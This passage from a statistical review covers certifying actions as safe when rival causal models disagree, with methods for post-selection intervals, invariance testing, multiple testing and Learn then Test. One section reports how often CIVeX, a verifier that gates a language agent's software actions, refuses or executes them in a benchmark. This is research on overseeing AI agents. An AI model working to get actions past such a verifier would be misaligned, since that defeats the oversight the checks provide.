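This Bonferroni argument has two terms, so the correction does not depend on how many models are on the list. If α_s = α_t = 2.5%, each lower bound is 1.96 standard errors below its estimate, compared with 1.64 for a fixed list.

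### Intervals that allow for an unknown graph

Wang, Kolar and Drton (2023), in *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings*, apply this argument to causal orderings, which list the variables so that none influences an earlier one. There are far fewer orderings than graphs. If an ordering is correct, regressing each variable on the earlier ones leaves a residual independent of them. In a wrong ordering, some residual generally depends on the earlier variables if the noise is non-normal or the equations are nonlinear.

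With 12 variables, each ordering requires 11 regressions, and a correct ordering survives only if it passes all 11 tests. Wang and colleagues therefore correct for the number of regressions, so a 5% test rejects an ordering if any of its 11 p-values is below about 0.5%. They do not correct for the number of orderings. To bound an effect, they test the orderings at level α/2, compute an interval with error probability α/2 for each surviving ordering, and take the union. If the outcome comes before the treatment in a surviving ordering, they add zero to the union.

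Applied to daily stock returns in 12 industries, the method retained about one in 45,000 of the 479 million possible causal orderings, which still leaves more than 10,000. An algorithm that returned only one ordering put Manufacturing before Chemicals, implying that Chemicals had no effect on Manufacturing. The 90% confidence set for that effect consisted of zero, the interval from 0.268 to 0.413, and the interval from 0.980 to 1.093. Whether there is an effect depends on which retained ordering is correct, but all of them are compatible with a requirement that the effect not be negative.

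With linear equations and normal noise, the method keeps its guarantee but has no power to reject wrong orderings. In the original running example, where the estimates are −1 and 2, both models would usually remain, so the selection step would bring no benefit. Splitting a 5% error rate equally to include that step would weaken the smallest bound from −1.66 to −1.78.

Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, start from the PC algorithm, which removes links between variables that appear independent. A single mistaken test can lead it to the wrong graph, so they run the algorithm many times, adding random noise to the test statistics each time. At least one run may then come close to the statistics' true values and find the right graph. They discard runs that produce contradictory arrows, compute intervals for every graph compatible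 with the remaining runs, and take the union of those intervals.

For a 95% interval, they allow a 2.5% error probability for selection and 2.5% for estimation. They divide the selection share among all the independence tests, up to 360 in their ten-variable simulations, because the proof requires the original test statistics to all be reasonably accurate at once. The proof also assumes that the number of runs grows without limit. By its formula, 360 tests would require more than 10^1,000 runs to guarantee that one run has every statistic within one standard error of its true value. The evidence for using 50 or 100 runs therefore comes from the simulations.

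Strieder and Drton (2023), in *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models*, test the graph and the effect together, which avoids splitting the error between them. For each possible value of the effect, they test whether any graph could have produced the data with that value, and reject the value only if every graph's test rejects it. The remaining values form the confidence set. This is an intersection-union test, so it needs no correction for the number of graphs, but each joint test has a higher cut-off. With six variables, the test statistic must exceed 12.6 to reject a value, compared with 3.84 for an ordinary test of one effect in a known graph.

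Strieder and Drton assume linear equations and normal noise with the same variance for every variable. They tried the method on measurements of ten proteins, taking a conventionally accepted graph as the truth. Their 95% confidence sets contained 84 of the 90 effects. The sets from two bootstrap methods, which repeat the graph search on random redraws of the data, contained 66 and 72. In 67 of the 90 cases, Strieder and Drton's set included both zero and non-zero effects, so it was often unclear whether there was an effect.

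Gradu and colleagues do select a single graph, but they add random noise to the graphs' scores first. The noise limits how much the choice can depend on any one record, and therefore how much the double use of data can raise the error rate. The analyst then uses a stricter level for the interval:

(α − γ) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n log(2/γ)/2))

Here n is the number of records, a smaller ε means more noise, and γ is a small part of α that the analyst chooses. With 500 records, ε = 0.025 and the best choice of γ, an overall error rate of 5% requires intervals at about the 1.5% level, which are about a quarter longer than intervals at the 5% level. The required level does not depend on the number of graphs, a big advantage when there are millions. With five graphs, as in some of Gradu and colleagues' experiments, a Bonferroni correction would use the 1% level and need no noise.

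Their interval also targets a different quantity, the effect computed from the selected graph, whether or not that graph is correct. The score they use for normal variables assumes equal noise variances and ranks graphs higher when they leave less total variance unexplained. In the running example, T and Z have a total unexplained variance of 2 under the mediator model and 2.5 under the confounder model, so the mediator model ranks higher even if Z is a confounder. In that case, the interval around +2 would be valid for ψ_M, but the true effect would be −1.

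| Method | Target | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | True effect | Coverage of at least 1 − α in large samples | Stock returns in 12 industries: one in 45,000 orderings retained |
| Chang and colleagues | True effect | Coverage of at least 1 − α as the numbers of records and runs grow | Simulations with ten variables: close to 95% coverage with suitable settings, compared with under 65% when treating one learned graph as known |
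| Strieder and Drton | True effect | Coverage of at least 1 − α in large samples | Simulations with six variables: 98–100% coverage, compared with as little as 70% for a bootstrap |
| Gradu and colleagues | Effect computed from the selected graph | Coverage of at least 1 − α if the intervals are valid for each fixed graph | Simulations with ten unrelated variables: uncorrected error above 5% even with 10,000 records |

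### Testing for invariance across environments

Data from several environments, such as clinics with different dosing policies, can distinguish between models that data from a single environment cannot. Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, looks for the direct causes of one target variable. It assumes that the environments may change other parts of the system but not how the target responds to its direct causes, so the distribution of the target given those causes should be the same in every environment.

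The analyst tests this for every subset of the possible predictors, keeps the subsets that pass, and reports the variables that all of them have in common. With ten predictors there are 1,024 subsets, and each test can run at the full 5% level. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains why the procedure needs no correction:

1. The true set of direct causes is one of the subsets.
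2. Its invariance hypothesis is true, so its test rejects it with probability at most 5%.
3. If the true set survives, every variable common to all the surviving subsets must belong to it.
4. The analyst therefore reports a variable that is not a direct cause with probability at most 5%.

This limit holds no matter how many of the other 1,023 tests are wrong. Wrongly keeping a subset can only shorten the list of reported causes, and wrongly rejecting one can lengthen the list but cannot add a false cause as long as the true set is kept.

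If the environments differ little, many subsets survive and they may have no variable in common, but they can still be informative. Suppose the survivors are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The method reports no individual cause, but every surviving subset contains A or B, so the analyst can conclude that at least one of the two is a direct cause. In general, if every surviving subset contains at least k variables from a group, then at least k variables in that group are direct causes. All such conclusions hold whenever the true set survives, so the same 5% limit covers them together, even if the analyst chooses the groups after seeing the results.

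Applying this to Z can settle the dispute in the running example. Suppose a second clinic adds one unit to every dose but is otherwise identical. If Z is a mediator, average kidney function is one unit higher at the second clinic, but the relationship between dose and kidney function is the same at both. The empty set fails the test and {T} passes, so the analyst concludes that T influences Z. If Z is a confounder, average kidney function is the same at both clinics, but patients on any given dose have kidney function one unit lower at the second. Then {T} fails and the empty set passes. With 113 records from each clinic, the tests would usually detect differences of this size.

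To certify the action, the analyst also needs a lower bound for its effect, and so must again split the allowed error rate between the tests and the bounds. If the invariance tests have a 1% error rate and the bounds 4%, the false certification rate is at most 5%.

The result depends on the second clinic leaving Z's own mechanism unchanged. Suppose Z is a confounder, the second clinic's patients have kidney function one unit better, and its doctors add half a unit to each dose. The better kidney function raises the average dose by another half unit, so dose and kidney function are both one unit higher on average. The relationship between them is the same at both clinics. The empty set therefore fails and {T} passes, so the analyst chooses the wrong model, and more records would make this error more likely.

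### A hidden confounder that no model includes

All of these guarantees require the truth to lie within the class of models that the analyst searches. Suppose Z is a confounder in the running example, but the patients' general fitness U, which nobody recorded, also influences both dose and health:

T = 0.5Z + 0.5U + noise

Y = −T + 3Z + 2U + noise

Let U have variance 1 and be independent of Z, and choose the noise terms so that the variances of T and Z, and the variance of Y given T and Z, are the same as before. Fitter patients receive higher doses and do better anyway, so the regressions make the drug look more beneficial than it is. The confounder model now gives an effect of +1 and the mediator model gives +3, but the true effect is still −1. The intersection rule takes this harmful action in about 80% of samples, and in more than 99.9% when the samples are four times as large.

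In this case, no test on the data can show that the true model is missing, because T, Z and Y are jointly normal and both candidate models fit their distribution exactly. Wang and colleagues' method can sometimes detect that its assumptions are wrong, because it may reject every ordering. A decision-maker has to treat such an empty result as a refusal to certify the action, since otherwise the action would count as safe under every remaining model simply because none remain. But with linear equations and normal noise, the method cannot detect the hidden confounder. Strieder and Drton's confidence set always contains the effect from the best-fitting graph in their class, so it is never empty, however badly that class fits.

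Data from several environments can help if the hidden confounding is the same in all of them. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes BACKSHIFT, a method that compares covariances between environments so that constant confounding cancels. Suppose a second clinic varies its doses more, for reasons unrelated to its patients, and this adds 1 to the variance of T. Whether or not U exists, the covariance of T and Y then changes by exactly θ, which is −1 if Z is a confounder and 2 if Z is a mediator. But if fitness influences dosing differently at the second clinic, the confounding no longer cancels.

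The analyst could also add models with hidden confounders to the list, but such models often do not identify the effect. Chang and colleagues note that one could then use the entire number line as the interval, which is valid but uninformative. If one model on the list has such an interval, the intersection rule certifies no action. To make the rule usable again, someone has to limit how strong the hidden confounding can be, and in the running example that limit has to come from outside the records.

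## How many safe actions the intersection rule refuses

The intersection rule can refuse a safe action when noise pushes one model's lower bound below τ, even though the effect is above τ under every model. It may also refuse one because a wrong model implies an effect below τ. More records reduce the noise, but they cannot distinguish between observationally equivalent models.

### Noise when all the models agree

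Suppose every model-specific effect is 3 standard errors above τ. At the 5% level, a model certifies the action if its estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above τ. The probability of this is the test's power:

Φ(3 − 1.645) = Φ(1.355) ≈ 0.912,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If K estimates are independent, all of them pass with probability 0.912^K. This is about 63% for five models and 40% for ten, although every model is right that the action is safe.

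| Number of models | Independent estimates | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Independent, with a Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 83% | 85% | 88% | 72% |
| 5 | 63% | 74% | 85% | 24% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% | 82% | 2% |

The last column adds a Bonferroni correction, which the rule does not need. With five models, Bonferroni tests each one at the 1% level, so each estimate has to be 2.33 standard errors above τ. Each model then passes 75% of the time, but all five pass only 24% of the time, so the analyst refuses about three quarters of these safe actions.

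Assuming independence usually overstates how many safe actions the rule refuses. The estimates come from the same records, and the same chance deviations in Y enter every regression, so a sample that makes an action look safe under one model tends to make it look safe under the others. Designers of clinical trials face the same issue when a drug has to show a benefit on several outcomes. *A non-parametric approach for estimating the correlation between log-rank test statistics* (2026) uses the term "conjunctive power" for the probability that all the tests succeed, and notes that this probability rises with the correlation between them.

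The tests may not be positively correlated, especially if the models use different variables. But each test fails with probability 8.8%, so the probability that at least one of five fails is at most 44%, however the tests depend on one another, and the power for five models is at least 56%. For ten models, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 12%.

More data sharply reduces refusals of safe actions. Doubling the number of records moves each effect from 3 to 4.2 standard errors above τ, which raises the power for ten independent models from 40% to 95%. Models with effects far above τ nearly always pass, so most refusals come from the models whose effects are closest to τ.

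### Why the error rate can be far below α

Requiring several passes also makes false certifications rarer. If two effects are both just below τ and their estimates are independent, each estimate passes about 5% of the time and both pass about 0.25% of the time. With the correlation of 0.5 from the running example, both pass about 1.2% of the time.

*Improving Efficiency of Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses* (2021) works through this calculation for mediation analysis, where a researcher must show that a treatment affects a mediator and that the mediator affects the outcome. The researcher rejects only if the larger of two p-values is at most α. If one effect is zero and the other is large, the test of the large effect almost always rejects, so the error rate is about 1 × α. If both effects are zero, the error rate is α × α.

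A researcher who knew that the two effects were either both zero or both non-zero could run each test at level √α (about 22%) and still have an overall error rate of 5%. A decision-maker with rival causal models rarely knows anything like this. If one model's effect is just below τ and the other's is far above it, tests at the 22% level would certify the action about 22% of the time.

The rule's low error rate also means that it refuses many actions that are only slightly better than the threshold. *Optimal tests of the composite null hypothesis arising in mediation analysis* (2021) points out that the test has an error rate well below α and little power in a region around the point where both effects are zero. For example, if two effects are each 1 standard error above τ, one model alone certifies the action 26% of the time, but two independent models both do so only 7% of the time.

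Where Lehmann's theorem applies, a non-random test can use the spare error allowance to certify more safe actions only if it sometimes switches from certifying an action to refusing it when every estimate improves. That would be hard to defend in a safety test.

### Adjusting the power instead of the significance level

Under the intersection rule, a mistake in any one test can lead to refusing a safe action, so each test's probability of missing a safe effect needs adjusting. Schultzberg and colleagues prove this for A/B tests, randomised experiments that compare two versions of a product. If each of K tests misses a safe effect with probability at most β/K, then the probability that at least one test misses is at most β. Each test still runs at the full significance level α.

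In their example, a product change has to keep every guardrail metric within its margin. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten less than 11% of the time (0.8^10).

They also simulated five guardrails with 80% power each. A harmless change passed all five in 33% of experiments when the metrics were independent and in 77% when their correlations were 0.99. With larger samples chosen by their power adjustment, these figures rose to 87% and 97%. The adjustment has to provide enough power under the least favourable dependence between metrics, so it provides more than necessary when the metrics are positively correlated.

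The number of records needed grows slowly with the number of models. To have 80% power overall, a single test needs an effect 2.49 standard errors above the threshold. Five tests need 96% power each, which requires 3.40 standard errors and about 1.9 times as many records. Ten models need about 2.2 times as many records as one, and a hundred need about 3.3 times as many. An analyst who can still choose the sample size can therefore use a long list of models, provided that the action is safe under all of them.

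That condition is harder to meet with causal models than with guardrails. If a product change is harmless, every guardrail metric is within its margin, so a large enough experiment will usually show it. But a wrong causal model can put the effect of a safe action below τ, and then no sample size gives that model's test 80% power.

### When more records make refusal more certain

In the running example, the confounder model almost never certifies raising T as safe, even if Z is a mediator and the action is safe. The rare certifications are due to noise, and they almost disappear with four times as many records.

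Longer lists make such refusals more common. Suppose an action is safe and the list contains the true model and nine wrong ones. If each wrong model independently has a 10% chance of putting the effect below τ, all nine put it above τ only 39% of the time (0.9^9), so the rule would refuse 61% of safe actions even with unlimited passive data. Real models share assumptions, so their errors are not independent, but the example shows why adding implausible models to a list makes the rule refuse more safe actions, even though it never weakens the guarantee.

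The disagreement matters only for some thresholds:

| Threshold τ | Large-sample decision | If Z is a confounder (θ = −1) | If Z is a mediator (θ = +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Act | Safe action taken | Safe action taken |
| 0 | Refuse | Unsafe action refused | Safe action refused |
| 3 | Refuse | Unsafe action refused | Unsafe action refused |

With τ = −2, both models certify the action in about 80% of samples of 113 records and in more than 99.9% of samples four times as large. With any threshold between −1 and 2, the rule refuses the action more consistently as the sample grows, whether or not the refusal is mistaken.

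### The price of honesty

Zhao measures how much this kind of disagreement lengthens a confidence interval for the effect. An interval is honest if it contains the true effect with probability at least 1 − α whichever candidate model is true. Zhao divides the expected length of an honest interval by the length of the best interval available to someone who knows the true graph, and takes the largest ratio over the candidate models. A ratio of 1 means that not knowing the graph does not lengthen the interval.

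Zhao's main example is the dispute over Z with the added variable W, which influences T directly. The two models' effects differ by ab, where a is the slope between T and Z and b is the slope from Z to Y. Either of two links may be weak, with very different consequences:

- If the link between T and Z is weak, the data may not reveal its direction, but this hardly matters. With b = 3 and a = 0.01, the two effects differ by only 0.03. Zhao calls such a link benign.
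- If the link from W to T is weak, so is the correlation between W and Z that would settle the dispute, but the effects still differ by 3 in the running example. Zhao calls this link malignant.

To classify a weak link, Zhao deletes it and asks whether the remaining graph still determines the effect. Some links in this graph may be undirected, meaning that neither the data nor background knowledge settles their direction. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) restates Perković's 2020 theorem that the effect in such a graph is identifiable if and only if no possible causal path from the treatment to the outcome starts with an undirected link. Without the link from W to T, the path T − Z → Y starts with an undirected link, so the effect is not identifiable.

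The earlier example with blood pressure B passes this test because no possible causal path from the dose to health starts with the disputed link between B and kidney function. A rule that requires certification under both models therefore refuses only slightly more safe actions than a rule that requires it under one.

For a weak link to be benign, the equivalent graphs that include it must also agree on the effect. Zhao checked all 26,988 combinations of a five-variable graph and a weak link in it, with the outcome always last. Of these, 8,426 were benign and 14,302 were malignant. In the other 4,260, the graph without the link determines the effect, but the equivalent graphs with the link disagree about it, which also makes honest intervals long. For 8,186 of the benign combinations, the factor by which honesty lengthens the interval is exactly 1 in large samples. These counts don't measure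 how often each kind occurs in practice, but they show that harmful ambiguity is not limited to one example.

### Why an interval may not shrink when a union does

The running example illustrates the argument for malignant links, since its confounder and mediator models generate the same data but have effects of −1 and +2.

1. The confounder model may be true, so an honest 95% interval must contain −1 in at least 95% of samples.
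2. The mediator model may be true, so the interval must contain +2 in at least 95% of samples.
3. It therefore contains both values in at least 90% of samples.
4. An interval that contains both values contains everything between them, so in those samples it is at least 3 units long.

The honest interval's expected length is therefore at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, however many records there are. An analyst who knew the graph would have an interval about 1.57 units long with 113 records and 0.157 with a hundred times as many. The honest interval's expected length is at least 1.7 times that in the smaller sample and 17 times in the larger one. This minimum ratio grows with the square root of the sample size because the interval for a known graph keeps shrinking, while the 2.7 bound stays fixed.

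A union of the models' intervals avoids this because it can have a gap. With estimates of −1 and 2, the two-sided 95% intervals run from −1.78 to −0.22 and from 1.22 to 2.78. Their combined length is 3.14, twice that of one interval, and this ratio stays the same as both intervals shrink. In general, Zhao proves that the expected length of the union is at most the number of distinct adjustment sets times a factor that stays bounded as the sample grows.

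Zhao's simulations with five-variable graphs show both patterns. The table gives results for the extreme case where the weak link's coefficient is zero. The single interval covers the intervals of all graphs that pass a set of screening tests, while the union covers those of every candidate graph. Both lengths are given as multiples of the ideal interval's length.

| Weak link | Records | Lowest coverage when the analyst selects one graph | Median length of the honest interval | Median length of the union |
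|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 500 | 80% | 1.12 | 2.35 |
| Benign | 2,000 | 87% | 1.11 | 2.47 |
| Benign | 8,000 | 94% | 1.11 | 2.47 |
| Malignant | 500 | 26% | 3.95 | 3.20 |
| Malignant | 2,000 | 25% | 5.94 | 3.60 |
| Malignant | 8,000 | 26% | 10.02 | 3.70 |

Selecting one graph gives a short interval, but when there is a malignant link, that interval can miss the true effect about three quarters of the time.

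If the link from W to T is weak but present, passive data can eventually distinguish the two models. Suppose Z is a mediator and its correlation with W is 0.1. About 780 records would give a test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting the correlation and eliminating the confounder model. If the correlation were 0.05, the analyst would need about 3,100 records, and if it were zero, no number would be enough. Zhao's results assume linear equations, normal noise and no hidden confounders, and mostly consider one weak link at a time, so they may understate the difficulty in other settings.

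### A threshold between the models' answers

The union's bounded length does not help a decision-maker whose threshold lies between the models' effects. Certification depends only on the lowest value in the confidence set, and the union has the same lowest value as the shortest single interval that contains it.

No better bound can avoid this in the running example. A lower bound with 95% coverage under every candidate model must be at or below −1 in at least 95% of samples, because Z may be a confounder. If Z is a mediator, the bound is therefore at least 3 units below the true effect just as often.

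The gap in the union still helps in deciding what to do next. It rules out effects between −0.22 and 1.22, so the decision-maker knows that the action has either a clear harm or a clear benefit. A single interval from −1.78 to 2.78 would also include effects near zero, for which further investigation might not be worthwhile.

### How much CIVeX refuses

Rovai measured how often CIVeX, the verifier for language agents, refused actions in 1,890 simulated decisions. The decisions cover six kinds of software operation, such as restarting a service or deleting old logs, and about half of the proposed actions are harmful. In the benchmark's moderate confounding regime, any hidden confounder is weak. In its adversarial confounding regime, Rovai set the confounder's strength so that harmful actions look beneficial in the records and safe ones look harmful.

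The oracle in the table is given the true effects and executes every safe action. An execution is correct if the action is safe and false if it is harmful.

| Share of all decisions | Moderate (1,050 decisions) | Adversarial (840 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, correct executions | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| CIVeX, correct executions | 29.6% | 39.4% |
| CIVeX, false executions | 0% | 0% |
| CIVeX without experiments, correct executions | 20.8% | 0% |
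| CIVeX without experiments, false executions | 0% | 0% |

CIVeX thus executed about 60% of the safe actions in the moderate regime and 72% in the adversarial one. Its 5% error allowance allowed for about 45 false executions among the roughly 900 harmful actions, but it made none, which suggests that most of the harmful effects were well below zero.

Whether the refusals were worthwhile depends on the confounding. In the moderate regime, a simple rule that relied on the raw association in the records took every safe action and no harmful ones, so certification only blocked safe actions. In the adversarial regime, the same rule took harmful actions in 28.3% of decisions and safe ones in only 6.9%.

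Refusals were rare on another test set, which combines data on real infants from an American health programme with simulated outcomes. In this set, 93.5% of the 7,470 possible treatments were beneficial. CIVeX correctly approved treatment in 93.4% of cases and wrongly approved it in ten cases (0.13%). Without experiments, it correctly approved treatment in 88.3% of cases.

Rovai also tested CIVeX with graphs that were too pessimistic. In 750 moderate decisions, the graph declared some of the measured confounders latent, or unmeasured. When half or all of them were declared latent, correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9%, because CIVeX could no longer identify many of the effects. There were still no false executions. This mistake makes the verifier more cautious. The test did not cover the more dangerous mistake of omitting a real hidden confounder from the graph.

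CIVeX received only one graph for each decision, so its refusals came from noise, the cost limit or effects that the graph does not identify. The results therefore do not show how many safe actions are refused because several graphs must agree. A test of that would have to supply several graphs that identify different effects and count how often a wrong graph blocks a safe action.

### Recovering refused actions by experiment

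In the benchmark, experiments let CIVeX execute many actions it would otherwise have refused, raising the share of safe actions executed from 42% to 60% in the moderate regime and from zero to 72% in the adversarial one. But the experiments were idealised, because CIVeX received a perfectly randomised data set whenever a safe experiment was available. Rovai acknowledges that this does not realistically model the cost of exploration.

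An experiment can also resolve the disagreement in the running example. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of a group of patients a dose one unit above average and the other half a dose one unit below. If Z is a mediator and raising T improves Y by 2, about 28 patients are enough for an 80% chance of certifying the action at the 5% level. Randomisation removes all other influences on the dose, so the experiment estimates the true effect even if every candidate model is wrong.

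A smaller trial is enough if the researchers measure only whether kidney function responds to the dose. If Z is a mediator, about 13 patients give an 80% chance of rejecting the confounder model at the 2.5% level. The researchers can then use the mediator model to certify the action from the existing records, also at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

This shortcut still depends on the list of models. In the earlier case with patients' unrecorded fitness, Z is a confounder and the true effect is −1, but the confounder model's effect is +1. A trial that measures only Z would correctly eliminate the mediator model, and the harmful action would then usually be certified under the confounder model. A trial that measures Y would reveal the harm.

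Some experiments cannot distinguish the two models. If researchers fixed both the dose (T) and kidney function (Z), both models would predict Y = −T + 3Z + noise. An experiment also has to change only what the researchers think it changes. If patients on higher doses also received advice that improved their kidneys, Z would rise with T even if T had no effect on Z. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* notes that when an intervention's targets are unknown, finding them becomes part of the discovery problem.

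Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, study how to choose experiments in advance on a limited budget. They assume that the graph is known but that hidden confounders leave the quantity of interest known only to lie between two bounds. They rate each set of experiments by how much it is sure to narrow those bounds, whatever the results.

In one of their examples, the quantity is the share of people who would recover with a treatment but not without it. Based on the records, this share is between 0 and 0.6. Measuring the recovery rate either when everyone receives the treatment or when nobody does guarantees a range at most 0.5 wide. Measuring both rates guarantees a range at most 0.4 wide.

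Finding the best set of experiments is computationally hard, and even a graph with seven yes-or-no variables can have 16,384 candidate experiments. Maringgele and Etesami therefore discard experiments they can identify as useless from the graph alone, such as those whose results the analyst could already calculate from the records. On random graphs and 11 standard test networks, this removed between 50% and 88% of the candidates on average.

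Their criterion is not quite right for certifying safety, because it rewards lowering the upper bound as much as raising the lower bound. In the same example, suppose the recovery rate with treatment is found to be 50%. The range narrows from 0–0.6 to 0–0.5, but the lower bound stays at zero. A decision-maker who needs the share to be at least 0.1 would still have to refuse, so they should choose experiments by how far each experiment could raise the lower bound.

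## Corrections needed for many actions and repeated decisions

The intersection rule needs no correction for the number of candidate models because its guarantee depends only on the test under the true model. That guarantee covers only one decision about one action. A decision-maker who considers twenty actions, or a new one every day, has more chances to certify an unsafe one, regardless of the number of models.

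### Several safety conditions

Suppose raising the dose T must not lower the health score Y, and must not raise blood pressure or disturb sleep by more than set amounts. Checking these three requirements under four candidate models takes twelve tests. If the decision-maker acts only when all twelve pass, each test can use the full level α, as in Berger's tests of fabric standards.

An unsafe action violates at least one condition, and the test of that condition under the true model passes with probability at most α. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for p-values, showing that the largest of the conditions' p-values is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that at least one condition is violated.

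The guarantee covers only the conditions that the decision-maker tests. In an example from *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a program divides radio capacity among phones and has to keep the average delay below a limit for each of two classes of traffic. Across 100 runs, a method that tested only the first limit chose settings that broke the second 83% of the time, and a method that tested only the second limit broke the first 87% of the time. A method that tested both limits controlled both delays.

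### Several actions

For each action a and model k, let p_ak be the p-value for the hypothesis that the action's effect under that model is below τ. If the true model is on the list, the largest of these across the models,

p_a = max_k p_ak,

is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that action a is unsafe. The analyst now has one p-value per action, and the correction runs over the actions.

With 20 actions and 4 models, the correct Bonferroni threshold for each p-value is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. An action can be falsely certified only if its test under the true model goes wrong. There are only 20 such tests, so the overall error rate is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%. An analyst might instead divide by all 80 tests, but the resulting threshold of 0.05/80 = 0.000625 is stricter than necessary.

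The stricter threshold requires each estimate to be 3.23 standard errors above τ instead of 2.81, which would block many safe actions. If a safe action's effect is 4 standard errors above τ under all four models and the estimates are independent, the action passes 61% of the time at the correct threshold and 37% at the stricter one.

Without the correction for actions, the analyst would certify unsafe actions too often. Suppose all 20 actions are barely unsafe, tests under the false models always pass them, and the tests of different actions are independent. At the uncorrected 5% level, the analyst would certify at least one unsafe action 64% of the time.

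As with adjustment sets, the decision-maker needs the correction if they pick an action after seeing the results, but not if they commit to one in advance. They also do not need it if they will take either all 20 actions or none, because each action's safety is then another condition that must hold, assuming the actions do not interact.

All 20 p-values also depend on the same list of models. In the earlier example, where patients' fitness was unrecorded, every candidate model overstated the effect of raising the dose, so the rule would wrongly certify many dose increases together. Correcting for the number of actions does not fix this shared error.

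### Closed testing and testing in order

Closed testing is a general way to improve on Bonferroni:

1. For every group of actions, test at level α the hypothesis that all the actions in the group are unsafe.
2. Certify an action only if the tests reject this hypothesis for every group that contains it.

Suppose three actions have p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They form one group of three, three pairs and three single actions. If the analyst uses Bonferroni within each group, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0167 in the group of three, 0.025 in a pair and 0.05 for a single action for the test to reject. All seven tests reject, so the analyst can certify all three actions. Plain Bonferroni would compare every p-value with 0.0167 and certify only the first. This version of closed testing is Holm's method, which Hemerik uses as an example of the general approach.

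The proof resembles that of the intersection rule. The set of all unsafe actions is one of the groups. The analyst can certify any of these actions only by rejecting that group's hypothesis, and because the hypothesis is true, this happens with probability at most α. Groups of actions take the place of causal models, but here the list is known to include the right group because it contains every group. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, cite a 1988 result that any method with family-wise control is a closed test if it cannot be improved upon.

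If the analyst can rank the actions in advance from most to least likely to be safe, no correction is needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe fixed sequence testing, which tests each action at the full level α in the chosen order and stops at the first failure. The analyst cannot certify any unsafe action without first certifying the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, so the chance of certifying any unsafe action is at most α. For dose increases, a natural order would be from small to large. However, an early failure blocks every later action, even one with strong evidence of safety, and the analyst must choose the order without using the test data.

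### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, a method from 2021, applies these ideas to choosing the settings of a trained prediction model. A setting might be the confidence that a classifier needs before it gives an answer. Each setting has a risk, meaning its average loss on new cases, and the user wants a setting whose risk is at most some limit r. The method works as follows:

1. List the candidate settings. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds r.
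2. Measure each setting's average loss on calibration data, which are examples that nobody used to train the model, and compute a p-value.
3. Apply any method that keeps the family-wise error rate at α, such as Bonferroni or fixed sequence testing, and keep the settings whose null hypotheses it rejects.
4. Choose any of these settings. If there are none, do not use the model.

For losses between 0 and 1, a simple p-value is

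p = exp(−2n(r − R̂)²) if R̂ < r, and p = 1 otherwise,

where n is the number of calibration examples and R̂ is the average loss on them. It needs no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution.

With probability at least 1 − α, every setting that survives step 3 has a risk of at most r. The user can therefore choose among them by any other criterion, even one computed from the same data, without further correction, which is the main practical advantage of family-wise control.

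Farzaneh and Simeone use 12 settings of a program that classifies pictures of clothing, with an error limit of 20%, a permitted failure probability of 20% and 10,000 calibration images. The method keeps a setting only if its p-value is below 0.2/12, or about 0.017. Four settings have error rates of about 16% and p-values below 10⁻¹². The other eight have error rates just above 20% or close to 30%, so their p-values are 1. The method therefore keeps the first four, and the user picks the one with the lowest error rate.

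Over 100 random splits of the data, picking the setting with the lowest calibration error reportedly exceeded the limit in 53% of cases, compared with 3% for Learn then Test. A difference this large probably requires much smaller samples, because both methods choose the same setting in the example with 10,000 images.

An analyst with rival causal models can use the same procedure by treating actions as settings and using p_a as the p-value in step 2. This requires a much stronger assumption, because the p-values are valid only if the list of models contains the true one. Learn then Test needs no causal model because it measures the loss of every setting directly on calibration examples, which it assumes resemble future cases. The analyst needs one because records of past actions do not show what a different action would have done.

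Later work extends the method. Pareto testing, from 2023, uses part of the calibration data to find and rank the settings with the best trade-offs between several goals, then applies fixed sequence testing to the remaining data. Other versions limit a high percentile of the loss instead of its average, or combine a few human labels with many cheap labels from another AI model.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses Learn then Test to certify rules for when a reasoning model can stop early. The settings within each family of rules run from cautious to aggressive, so fixed sequence testing needs no correction within a family. The paper corrects only for the number of families, which is at most six. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies the same ordered testing to thresholds that determine which language model outputs to release.

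### The share of executed actions that are harmful

A 5% error rate, like CIVeX's guarantee, does not limit the share of executed actions that are harmful. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are barely unsafe and 100 are safe. If each test has a 5% error rate and 60% power, the tests certify on average 900 × 0.05 = 45 unsafe actions and 100 × 0.60 = 60 safe ones. Of the 105 executed actions, 45 (43%) are harmful, even though every test meets its 5% error rate.

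The share of executed actions that are harmful depends on how many of the agent's proposals are safe, as well as on the quality of the tests. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposed actions were safe, about 50 of the 56 executed actions would be harmful.

The false discovery rate is the average share of certified actions that are unsafe, where the share counts as zero if the analyst certifies nothing. The standard way to keep it at or below a level q is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values of the m actions from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and certifies the first k actions. With 20 actions and q = 5%, if the procedure certifies only one action, that action's p-value must be at most 0.0025, the same threshold as with Bonferroni. If it certifies ten, each p-value must be at most 0.025.

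The following table gives approximate averages for the 1,000 proposals, assuming independent tests and safe actions whose effects are all equally far above τ.

| Method | p-value required | Harmful actions executed | Safe actions executed | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 45 | 60 | 43% |
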